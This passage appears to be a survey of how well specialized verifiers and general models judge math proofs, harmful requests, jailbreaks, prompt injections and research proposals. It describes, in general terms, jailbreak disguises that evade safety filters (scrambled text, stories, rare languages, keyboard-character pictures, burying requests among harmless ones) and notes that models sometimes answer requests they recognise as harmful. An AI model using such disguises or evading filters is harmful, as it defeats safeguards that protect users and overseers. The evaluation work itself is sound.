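They used an AI coding agent to search for prompts and found 12 that together led gpt-oss-120b to the actual error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs. With the strictest prompt alone, the model found the error in only 108. But rejecting a proof whenever any prompt raises an objection would be far too strict, since some of the prompts lead the model to reject more than a third of valid proofs. The final version therefore makes 12 calls with a mixture of general and specialized prompts, and accepts a proof if at least 8 calls approve it. On one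 benchmark, this raised Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%, above both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those two models had only one call per proof, so the comparison shows that a small model can reach their level with more calls, but not that it's better for the same amount of judging.

A reference solution can also help. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that cheap judges matched the accuracy of frontier models when given a reference solution, perhaps because they no longer had to solve the problem themselves. Dekoninck and colleagues saw a weaker version of this pattern. A reference solution added 4.7 points for the untrained 8-billion-parameter model and nothing for GPT-5, though none of the changes were statistically significant.

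Reference solutions and marking schemes matter more when the judge has to give partial credit. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts score 435 proofs from 0 to 7 and tried to reproduce the scores with general models. Given only the problem and the proof, o3 was off by 1.68 points on average. Adding a reference solution cut the error to 1.33, adding a marking scheme cut it to 1.07, and adding both cut it to 0.96. Taking the median of five runs with both, which Ma and colleagues call ProofGrader, cut it to 0.93. Without a reference solution or marking scheme, o3 was especially generous to bad proofs, overrating those worth 0 to 2 points by 1.7 points on average.

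ProofGrader also chose one of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. Human experts gave its choices an average of 4.14 points. The best possible choices would have averaged 4.62, and those of an o3 judge that answered only "correct" or "incorrect" averaged 2.48. A yes-or-no judge would reject both a nearly complete proof and a hopeless one, so when it rejects all 16, it has no basis for choosing among them.

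ProofGrader depends heavily on its marking schemes. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them from the reference solutions, and the human experts graded with the same schemes. o3 agreed less with the experts when it used a different scheme for the same problem.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) set a harder test by planting errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They measured agreement with expert grades on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and large disagreements count much more than small ones. Two experts' grades agreed at 0.76. No model they tested with standard prompting reached 0.70, even when given a reference solution and marking scheme, and the best score without these aids was 0.53.

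Training helped only when the judge also had the reference material. Ospanov and colleagues trained two Qwen3.5 models on synthetic flawed proofs, including some for problems from the same olympiad. With the reference material, the 9-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.02 to 0.35 and the 27-billion-parameter model's from 0.36 to 0.47. Without it, both scored below 0.10 after training. Both models had reasoning mode off, so these scores probably understate what they can do.

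Small reward models weren't much use for choosing among another model's gradings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded each solution 16 times, and a majority vote over its grades scored 0.64. When each of four small reward models picked one of the 16 gradings instead, the scores were between 0.59 and 0.61. None of these reward models had been trained to judge gradings, which may explain the lower scores.

In another approach, which worked better, the judge writes a defense of every possible grade from 0 to 7, then rates how fair the defenses are. It rates more often the defenses of grades that look promising or that it has seldom tested. Compared with majority voting, this raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.45 to 0.63 and that of the untrained 27-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.30 to 0.57. The method requires a reference solution and marking scheme, which exist for olympiad problems but not for most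 new mathematics.

### Training a verifier on expert annotations

The clearest win for a specialized proof checker comes from AdvancedMathBench, which Kong and colleagues published in July 2026. It covers undergraduate mathematics and doctoral qualifying exams, and its verification test has 888 proofs written by language models. One is an attempted proof that the circle is the shortest curve enclosing a given area. It shows that a shortest curve would have to be a circle, and concludes from this that the circle is shortest. Experts marked that step as a fatal error because the proof never shows that a shortest curve exists. They marked an earlier sign error as recoverable.

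General models differ widely in how strict they are with such proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid ones but caught 37.9% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting ("xhigh") accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and caught 73.3% of the invalid ones. When Kong and colleagues also graded the reasons for each verdict, with partial credit for finding the wrong error, GPT-5.5's score on invalid proofs fell to 55.1%.

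They built their own verifier from Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a general model with 35 billion parameters, in four steps:

1. They ran the untrained model several times on each candidate proof and favored proofs on which its verdicts varied, since obvious cases teach it little. Experts annotated about 2,000 proofs in all, explaining what was wrong and where.
2. Most of these difficult proofs contained errors, so a model trained on them alone could learn to reject almost everything. To balance the set, the team had models repair flawed proofs by following the experts' corrections. About 1,200 repaired proofs passed a check by strong models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 and became examples of valid proofs.
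3. During reinforcement learning, another model compared the verifier's explanation with the expert's. A wrong verdict earned 0. A correct rejection earned 0.5 if it missed the fatal error, 0.75 if it found that error but was otherwise incomplete, and 1 if it matched the expert on everything important.
4. In use, the finished verifier checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight passes approve. This rule comes from *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025).

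Kong and colleagues tested each stage on 94 proofs that they had kept out of training:

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs caught | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 63.2 | 80.0 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65.0 | 75.8 | 69.9 |
| 35B model before training | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Reward for correct verdicts only | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
| Reward for correct reasons too | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
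| Additional expert annotations | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 |
| Repaired proofs | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
| Eight passes, all must accept | 79.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 |

Each of the last four rows adds something to the row above it, except the reward for reasons, which replaces the simpler reward. The repaired proofs made the biggest difference. Before that, the extra annotations had made the verifier good at catching errors but so strict that it rejected 43% of the valid proofs. The repaired proofs raised acceptance of valid proofs by almost 25 points and lowered the catch rate by less than 3 points.

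### How fair is the comparison with GPT-5.5?

The final verifier's 11.5-point lead over GPT-5.5 is partly due to its eight passes. Without them it scored 79.1, still 8.5 points ahead. Requiring eight approvals from GPT-5.5 as well might not help it, because it already rejects more than a third of the valid proofs in a single pass and the rule could only make it stricter. A fair test would let each model use the voting rule that suits it best.

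A larger concern is that although the 94 proofs were new to the verifier, the problems may not have been. Kong and colleagues collected training proofs for the benchmark's own problems, and the benchmark often has several proofs of the same problem. The verifier could therefore have learned where proofs of a particular theorem tend to go wrong. That is useful for scoring more proofs of the same problems, which is what they built it for, but it makes the result weaker evidence of how the verifier would do on a new theorem. OPC-R1-8B's drop on undergraduate proofs is a reason to expect it would do somewhat worse.

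The verifier's prompt also includes a reference solution, which the standard prompt for the 888-proof test lacks. It's unclear whether GPT-5.5's prompt included one for these 94 proofs. If it didn't, part of the gap may come from the reference solution rather than from training.

The sample is also small. If half of the 94 proofs are valid, a rate near 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points. GPT-5.5 scored 76.0 on all 888 proofs, so either these 94 were unusually hard for it or its score on them was low by chance. These concerns all apply less strongly to the comparison between the 35-billion-parameter model before and after training than to the comparison with GPT-5.5. Without the eight passes, the model's score rose from 61.5 to 79.1, which is good evidence that training made it much better at judging this kind of proof.

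### Why eight passes are not eight opinions

A single pass of the trained verifier accepts 81.4% of valid proofs. If eight passes made their mistakes independently, the share of valid proofs that survived all eight would be:

$$0.814^8 \approx 0.19$$

The rule would then reject about four out of five valid proofs. It actually accepted 79.4% of valid proofs, almost as many as after one pass. So when the verifier accepts a valid proof once, it nearly always accepts it again, and it repeatedly rejects the same valid proofs.

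The same holds for invalid proofs. One pass misses 23.0% of them. If eight passes were independent, all eight would miss fewer than one in 100,000, but they actually all missed 15%. Only about 1.1 independent passes on the valid proofs and 1.3 on the invalid ones would produce the same results as the eight actual passes.

Because of this overlap, the rule lowers acceptance by only 2 points. The overlap also limits what the rule can achieve. Repeated passes will find flaws that the verifier misses only occasionally, but if it consistently misses a certain kind of flaw, running it 80 times won't help much. Varying the prompts, as Naik and colleagues did, is one way to make the passes less alike. Using different models is another, but it helps only to the extent that their errors differ.

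### Does it take a good prover to check a proof?

Checking is often easier than solving. For example, it's easy to confirm that 7,919 × 6,997 = 55,409,243, but much harder to find the two factors from the product. If proofs worked the same way, a weak prover could still oversee a strong one well.

Kong and colleagues looked at this using 31 qualifying-exam problems and 11 general models. Each model tried to prove the theorems, and each also judged 91 proofs of the same theorems by language models, with credit for correct reasons. They then compared the models' rankings, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they're unrelated:

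| Ability as a checker | Correlation with proving ability |
|---|---|
| Catching invalid proofs | 0.784 |
| Accepting valid proofs | −0.492 |
| Balanced F1 | 0.214 |

Better provers were clearly better at catching invalid proofs. This makes sense, because someone who can prove a theorem knows which steps are difficult and what a complete argument needs. But better provers also tended to reject more valid proofs, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. GPT-5.5-xhigh was the best prover, with 62% of its attempts succeeding, but it accepted only 53% of the valid proofs and had a balanced F1 of 58.0. GLM-5.2 succeeded on only 36% of its attempts but had the highest balanced F1, at 68.1.

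With only 11 models, the first correlation is statistically significant and the other two aren't. Kong and colleagues' own verifier also graded the models' attempts at proving the theorems, so its errors affect the ranking of provers. The 0.214 correlation doesn't show that proving ability hardly matters, because proving ability seems to matter for catching flaws. A new prompt or some training can often make an overly strict judge more lenient, as the repaired proofs did for the 35-billion-parameter model, but a judge that can't detect a flaw at all is harder to fix.

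Even strong provers miss a kind of error that they seldom make themselves. Leaps in reasoning and incomplete arguments accounted for about 30% of GPT-5.5's own failed proofs, but 88% of the invalid proofs it wrongly accepted from others.

### Formal proof checkers

Lean's proof checker is an extreme case of specialization, since it can only check proofs but does so exactly. Lean is a programming language in which people can state theorems and write proofs for a computer to check. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes its design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. A proof term is a complete record of an argument that spells out every application of a rule. A person, a search program or a language model can produce it by any method. The kernel then checks it by fixed rules and rejects it if anything fails to follow.

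The capability gap does no harm here. The kernel has no mathematical insight and couldn't find an interesting proof, but it can check one written by a system far more capable than any person. How persuasive the proof sounds doesn't affect the check. De Moura (2026), who created the language, points out in *Lean* that users can export proofs and have them checked independently, which reduces the reliance on any one program. De Moura's example is a $1,000 Erdős prize problem, which Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon resolved with a Lean proof that ChatGPT wrote.

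Such checkers address what the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no one can personally verify every result they rely on. But the kernel accepts only complete formal proofs, so someone has to translate an ordinary written proof before the kernel can check it. In 2025 this was a severe limitation. Dekoninck and colleagues found that the best openly available formal prover solved less than 19% of a set of Putnam problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved almost 83% of them in ordinary language. Language models have since become much better at writing Lean.

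The kernel can't check whether the formal statement is what people had in mind. For example, the claim that $(a-b)(b-a) = 0$ for any two whole numbers is false in ordinary arithmetic, since 5 and 3 give 2 × (−2) = −4. But Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, and subtraction stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0 and the product is 0. Someone who states the claim about natural numbers in Lean can therefore prove it, and the kernel will correctly accept the proof.

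A mathematician would spot this in a one-line statement. It's much harder to spot when a theorem rests on hundreds of lines of new definitions, or when the statement is supposed to express what it means for software to be secure. Then either a person has to decide whether the formal version matches the intention, or another model does, and that model's judgment is open to the same doubts as before.

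## Which is better at detecting harmful requests and responses?

On ordinary requests and responses, the best small safety classifiers catch as many harmful messages as the best general models and answer several times faster. When users disguise their requests, general models do better, mostly because they raise far fewer false alarms. Much of the evidence comes from two benchmarks by the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a research centre in Paris. The earlier one favored general models much more strongly.

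### BELLS and the "bitter lesson"

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compares six general models with five safety filters on the market. Its benchmark, BELLS, has 330 plainly harmful requests, 330 harmless ones and more than 4,000 harmful ones disguised with *jailbreaks*, such as scrambling the text or wrapping the request in a story. The general models received a short prompt to output 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one.

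The BELLS score gives half its weight to avoiding false alarms and splits the other half between the two catch rates:

$$\text{Score} = \tfrac{1}{4}\,c_{\text{disguised}} + \tfrac{1}{4}\,c_{\text{plain}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-f)$$

| Overseer | Plain harmful requests caught | Disguised harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
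| Mistral Large | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| NeMo (NVIDIA) | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| LangKit | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% | 0.665 |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

(The paper's own table appears to have the headings of the two catch rates swapped, judging from its results by category.)

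All six general models scored above all five filters, although the lowest of the six, Mistral Large, scored about the same as NeMo. Mariaccia and colleagues called this the "bitter lesson" of misuse detection, after a pattern in AI research where general methods that use more computing power overtake specialized ones. They wrote in a blog post, also called *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, that they hadn't expected such a simple baseline to win.

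The result is weaker evidence against specialization than it looks. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are jailbreak detectors, so it's not surprising that they missed nearly all the plain requests. NeMo, the best of the five filters, was GPT-3.5, a general model, with an elaborate prompt. The score also counts false alarms only on plain requests, so a filter could flag every disguised message, harmful or not, without lowering its score. And GPT-4 helped label the data, which may have raised its own score.

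Mariaccia and colleagues also found that general models often answer requests that they can recognize as harmful. In separate tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this up to 30% of the time and Mistral Large more than half the time. Having a model check requests in a separate call can therefore stop it from answering some of them.

### A broader test

*BELLS-O*, published in June 2026, covers 33 systems from 17 developers. It tests each specialized system only on the job its developers built it for, which removes the mismatch that hurt the jailbreak detectors in BELLS. The data include 1,400 requests (100 in each of 11 categories of harm, plus 300 harmless ones) and 1,300 request-response pairs. They exclude borderline cases. Every general model received the same short prompt and ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting.

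An early run showed that such a test can easily favor one overseer. Ministral 3B, a small general model from the French company Mistral, caught about 97% of the harmful requests, far more than any other system. An uncensored Mistral model had written some of those requests, and the team suspected that Ministral was recognizing the style of a related model. After a model from outside the test paraphrased the synthetic requests, Ministral's catch rate fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores barely changed.

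### Plain requests and responses

The best systems of both kinds caught between 93% and 96% of harmful messages, and *BELLS-O* found no significant difference between the classes among the leaders. These are some of the results, with the specialized classifiers first:

| System | Requests: caught / false alarms | Responses: caught / false alarms | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.9% / 0.0% | 95.8% / 0.0% | 0.19 |
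| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 92.7% / 0.7% | 92.8% / 0.7% | 0.19 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 70.4% / 2.0% | 82.3% / 2.7% | 0.29 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% / 0.3% | 94.6% / 0.2% | 0.72 |
| Ministral 3B | 92.9% / 1.7% | 96.1% / 6.9% | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.5% / 0.3% | 95.4% / 0.0% | 1.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.0% / 0.0% | 91.3% / 0.0% | – |

A classifier with 0.6 billion parameters scores within about 2 points of the leader on detecting harmful requests, so size matters little for this task. Scores vary much more within each class than between the best specialized verifier and the best general model. Among the specialized verifiers, Google's ShieldGemma 2B caught only 18.3% of harmful requests, and among the general models, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 64.6%.

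Some of these differences come from how strictly each system defines harm. Qwen3Guard can label a message "controversial", and the team counted that label as harmful. Otherwise the 8B version would have caught 82.3% of harmful requests instead of 94.9%. The stricter definition caused no false alarms in this test, but the test has no borderline messages, which a strict filter is most likely to misjudge.

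General models' accuracy depends on how the prompt is worded. With a longer prompt written like a content policy instead of the short one, GPT-5.2's accuracy on requests fell from 93.9% to 86.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 74.5% to 84.5%. Giving every model the same prompt treats them equally but understates how accurate Claude can be.

Several general models detected harm much more reliably in responses than in requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 38% of the requests about self-harm and 89% of the matching responses, while GPT-5.2 caught 67% and 95%. Perhaps a reply with dangerous instructions looks more like an attempt to do harm than a message from someone in distress does. The responses were also unusually blatant, because they came from an uncensored model told to be as harmful as possible.

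General models did worse in *Safety-Flag* (2026), where on average they flagged 32.9% of harmless items and missed 18.2% of harmful ones. Two classifiers with 7 billion parameters did better on both counts. WildGuard flagged 13.1% of harmless items and missed 10.9% of harmful ones, while Aegis flagged 18.7% and missed 16.7%. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma 9B flagged less than 5% of harmless items, but missed 34.5% and 50.2% of harmful ones. The average for general models doesn't show how well the best of them did, and some classifiers may have trained on data from the same benchmarks. Still, the general models' high false-alarm rate suggests that they look better in *BELLS-O* partly because its harmless requests are so clearly harmless.

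Specialized classifiers have a different weakness. One that scores well on one list of harms may not score well on another. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out that existing datasets each cover only some risks and define them inconsistently. They collected 32,460 human-labeled samples in 15 categories of harm, then built a system that sends each conversation to a classifier specialized in the relevant type of threat. The system identified specific threats better than strong existing classifiers and generalized better to unfamiliar data. As with Pan's tiny reward models, dividing the work among narrower specialists helped.

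### Disguised requests

For jailbreaks, *BELLS-O* uses about 19,000 prompts from four datasets. Some prompts disguise the text itself, some give the request an innocent-sounding purpose, and others hide it among harmless questions. *BELLS-O* also puts harmless requests into the same disguises and counts any flag on them as a false alarm.

The median false-alarm rate on these disguised harmless requests was 50.4% for the five dedicated detectors and 14.2% for the 14 general models. General models also had the higher median catch rate on three of the four datasets. Lakera Guard caught the largest share of harmful prompts, 95.3%, but it also flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones, so its verdict carried little information about whether the request inside the disguise was harmful. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of the harmful prompts and flagged 15.9% of the harmless ones.

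The team's explanation is that specialists do well when the task is close to a stable list of harms, as in ordinary content moderation, but many of them react to the surface form of unusual inputs, while general models can draw on a broader understanding of the text. The results by type of disguise fit this account. When a harmful request was in a language with little training data, the median catch rate was 80.2% for general models and 16.6% for specialists. When the request was placed among harmless questions, so that the whole message looked ordinary, the medians were about 90% and 6%.

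The comparison depends on what a detector is supposed to detect, though. A developer might want to block every jailbreak attempt, because few ordinary users have a reason to disguise a harmless question. By that standard, many of the dedicated detectors' false alarms would count as correct detections. The 50.4% figure also depends heavily on one dataset, in which every harmless prompt disguises the same sentence. Meta's two Prompt Guard 2 models flagged about 12% of the disguised harmless prompts in the team's main dataset, close to the general models' rate, but roughly half of those in the single-sentence dataset.

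General models also did poorly on harmful requests drawn as pictures made of keyboard characters, with a median catch rate of 10.1%. Two dedicated detectors caught most of these requests but also flagged nearly all the harmless pictures. The team ran the jailbreak tests only once, assuming that results would vary as little between runs as they had on content moderation.

### Prompt injection

A *prompt injection* is text intended to override a developer's instructions to a model. It may appear in a web page or document the model reads, and the requested action needn't be harmful in itself.

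In *BELLS-O*, two dedicated detectors caught more prompt injections than any general model, the best of which caught 69.2%. PIGuard caught 92.1% and flagged 0.3% of harmless prompts, while Lakera Guard caught 95.6% and flagged 14.4%.

But the team asked the general models whether each prompt was harmful, not whether it was an injection, so a model that correctly judged an injection harmless was scored as missing it. Nearly all the detectors' lead comes from one of the two datasets, where many injections ask for something fairly innocuous. GPT-5.2 caught 36.5% of the injections in that dataset and PIGuard caught 85.2%. On the other dataset, GPT-5.2 caught 96.0% and PIGuard 99.0%. Asking the general models about injections directly might close much of the gap, so these results are weak evidence that they can't recognize one.

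### Do stronger general models catch more?

Mostly they don't. *BELLS-O* compares six pairs of related models on disguised requests, each with a newer or larger model as the second of the pair:

| Pair | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | 76.6% → 77.7% | 25.6% → 14.4% |
| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 | 90.5% → 86.4% | 15.9% → 12.5% |
| GPT-5 nano → GPT-5 mini | 89.1% → 81.5% | 17.9% → 7.6% |
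| Ministral 3B → 14B | 74.4% → 68.3% | 29.3% → 9.7% |
| Ministral 14B → Mistral Large 3 | 68.3% → 68.2% | 9.7% → 6.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b → gpt-oss-120b | 67.3% → 88.2% | 9.1% → 14.7% |

False alarms fell in five of the six pairs, and only gpt-oss caught many more harmful requests. In three of those five pairs, the share of harmful requests caught also fell. Raising a classifier's threshold would have the same effect, so those models may be partly more lenient rather than better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Ministral's change looks more like a real improvement, because its false alarm rate fell by almost 20 points while its catch rate fell by 6.

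Claude's figures include the effect of the safety classifiers that Anthropic runs around its models. These classifiers sometimes blocked a test prompt before Claude could give a verdict, and the team counted each block as a flag. Without the blocks, the false-alarm rates would be 14.2% for Sonnet 4.5 and 3.5% for Sonnet 4.6. So most of Sonnet 4.6's false alarms came from the classifiers, which outside developers can't test separately.

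### False alarms at scale

Harmful requests are usually rare, which makes even a low false-alarm rate expensive. Suppose a service receives a million harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, and a filter catches 95% of the harmful ones. With PIGuard's false-alarm rate of 0.3%, it would flag 3,000 harmless requests. With Lakera Guard's 14.4%, it would flag 144,000. Even in the better case, the share of flags that are right is only about 3%:

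$$\frac{95}{95 + 3{,}000} \approx 0.031$$

In the worse case, only about 0.07% of flags, or one in 1,500, are right. For half of the flags to be right, the filter could flag no more than 95 of the million harmless requests, a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%.

Current benchmarks are too small to show whether any filter is that good. Qwen3Guard 8B flagged none of the 300 harmless requests in *BELLS-O*, but that result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 1.3%, or 13,000 per million harmless requests. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 0.01%, a filter would have to process about 30,000 harmless requests without a false alarm.

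By the same arithmetic, the dedicated detectors' 50.4% false-alarm rate on disguised harmless requests is less worrying, because ordinary users seldom write such requests. If one harmless request in 1,000 looked like a jailbreak, a detector with that rate would flag about 500 of them per million requests, and a general model with a rate of 14.2% would flag about 140. Both numbers are small compared with the 3,000 false alarms that a 0.3% rate produces on ordinary traffic. The difference could matter much more for a service whose users often write fiction or discuss security research.

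### Judging by a written policy

OpenAI has compared prompted reasoning models with models it trained to apply safety policies. Like specialized verifiers, its gpt-oss-safeguard models have specialized training, but they don't have a fixed policy. A developer includes a written policy in the prompt with the message to be checked, and the model reasons about whether the message breaks the policy. The developer can therefore change the rules as easily as with a general judge.

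OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives results on one internal test and two public ones. In the internal test, each model received several policies at once, and its answer counted as correct only if it was right about all of them. Under this strict scoring, a model that was right about each of five policies 86% of the time would pass only 47% of the time if its errors were independent. The public tests use the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of flags that are correct.

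| Model | Several policies at once (accuracy) | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner (internal to OpenAI) | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The gpt-oss-safeguard models are gpt-oss models with extra training, so the table shows what that training added. It raised scores by 12 to 14 points on the internal test and by 2.5 to 4.2 points on the public ones. Increasing model size raised scores much less. The 20-billion-parameter version scored about the same as GPT-5, slightly higher on two tests and slightly lower on ToxicChat.

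OpenAI wrote the policies and labels for the internal test, which could favor models it had trained on similar material. But gpt-oss-safeguard-20b also outperformed the plain gpt-oss-20b in *BELLS-O*, an independent evaluation, where it caught 89.0% of harmful requests and the plain model caught 61.9%. The plain model failed to give a usable verdict on about a fifth of the harmful requests. The larger gpt-oss-120b, which had no safeguard training, did better than both.

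OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons from a policy. It suggests that a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for complex risks. It recommends policy-based reasoning when a harm is new or changing, when the subject is too subtle for a small classifier, when there are too few examples to train one, or when a good explanation matters more than a quick answer.

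### Speed and cost

On content moderation, the median specialized system in *BELLS-O* was about five times faster than the median general model. Part of that advantage came from running many of the specialists on the team's own hardware, while calls to the general models travelled over a network. Among systems that ran remotely, the specialists were about three times faster. On jailbreaks, the median specialist was 37 times faster, partly because some dedicated detectors are very small. The Prompt Guard 2 models, for example, have 22 and 86 million parameters.

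Cost depends more on how a developer runs the system. At the prices in *BELLS-O*, processing a million requests one at a time with Qwen3Guard 8B would cost about $129, more than gpt-oss-120b ($64) or Ministral 3B ($29) but less than GPT-5.2 (about $490). Processing them in large batches on a cheaper chip would reduce Qwen3Guard's cost to about $4. The prices for the general models already reflect batching by the companies that host them, so $4 is the better figure to compare with them for a busy service. A small service that rents a chip and leaves it idle most of the day could pay far more per request.

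OpenAI's reasoning overseer, Safety Reasoner, takes too much time and computing power to check everything, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose what it examines. Safety Reasoner sometimes runs while the user is already receiving the answer, and OpenAI can still step in if the overseer finds a problem. Even so, OpenAI has devoted up to 16% of total computing power to safety reasoning in some recent launches, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

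## What can either do when there is no answer key?

A specialized verifier learns from labeled verdicts. Many math problems have known answers, and experts can mark proofs, as they did for Kong and colleagues' proof checker. It's much harder to get reliable labels for whether a safety research proposal is sound, or whether an AI agent hid something from its user. A general judge can give a verdict on such questions without any labels, but then nobody knows how often it is right.

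General judges come close to human accuracy when people have already broken the question down into explicit requirements, but do little better than guessing when the only standard is an expert's overall opinion.

### When the experts disagree

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. One was a plan to measure whether a model can attack a monitoring system more easily after observing details such as its delays. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four scoring each one.

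At first, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals for the same question, a second researcher agreed only 53% of the time. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Recordings of these discussions show that 17% of the disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal and 9% because someone didn't know about earlier work, problems that discussion can fix. But 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, and 21% from different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count.

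To get usable labels, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs on which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least 2 points apart. Other researchers' scores agreed with these labels 77% of the time, or 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. Experts probably agree less often on ordinary pairs, since the benchmark pairs were chosen for being clear. Scoring and discussion took about 90 hours of researchers' time, or roughly an hour per pair in the final benchmark. Training a specialized verifier on thousands of such labels would be very expensive.

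The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time. The lowest score was about 41%. With 92 independent pairs, the margin of error for a model that guesses is:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{92}} \approx 0.10$$

Any score between about 40% and 60% is consistent with guessing. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the 92 pairs reuse only 50 proposals. Baig and colleagues also tested 19 models, and if 19 models guessed independently, the best would typically score about 60%.

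Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time, but both comparisons use the same few pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues note that both are among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. Skill at agent tasks doesn't seem to guarantee good judgment of proposals, but 92 pairs are too few to rank the models.

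Part of the problem may be easy to fix. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals were written for different questions, which implies it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. Both proposals in each of those 18 pairs answered the same question, and models tended to favor the one that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to focus on that. Removing the question from the prompt raised models' accuracy on these 18 pairs by 17 points.

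Baig and colleagues also tried putting examples of the researchers' preferences in the prompt, which takes fewer resources than training a model on them. This helped only some models. The models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. A verifier trained on a small set of labels could easily learn the same shortcuts.

One reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* objected that the test was unfair to both the researchers and the models. The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models couldn't search the web. More time might have produced better labels and better verdicts.

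A model can also disagree with experts without being wrong. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) instead scored research judgment by results. In eight AI research tasks, a model chose experiments and interpreted the outcomes while a separate coding agent ran them. The best human attempt needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This is a different skill from judging a written proposal, because the model sees the result of each experiment before choosing the next. Still, the finding suggests that low scores on TASTE don't prove poor research judgment in general.

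### Replacing the question with a checklist

One way around disputed labels is to replace a broad question with requirements that people can check. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, gave general judges 2,458 such items, each with an AI agent's output and one requirement. The outputs were research reports averaging about 7,000 tokens and logs of coding work averaging about 49,000. Two groups of people labeled every item, agreed on 90.4% of them, and rechecked the rest. These are some of the balanced accuracies:

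| Judge | Research reports | Coding logs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| People | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best models are about as accurate as people. They may even be slightly more accurate, because any answer the two groups of people agreed on was counted as correct, so mistakes the groups shared counted against the models. Model size matters much more for the long coding logs, where the 9-billion-parameter model is 18 points behind the leader, than for the reports, where it is less than 7 behind.

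Peng and colleagues found that judges often accept partial evidence that a requirement was met. In one example, the requirement was that a coding assistant must not quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions. A user asked the assistant to paste a secret key, and it refused but mentioned the hidden rule that forbade it. The judge passed the response because the assistant had refused, even though the requirement was about the instructions rather than the key. Judges also make the opposite mistake and add conditions that the requirement doesn't contain.

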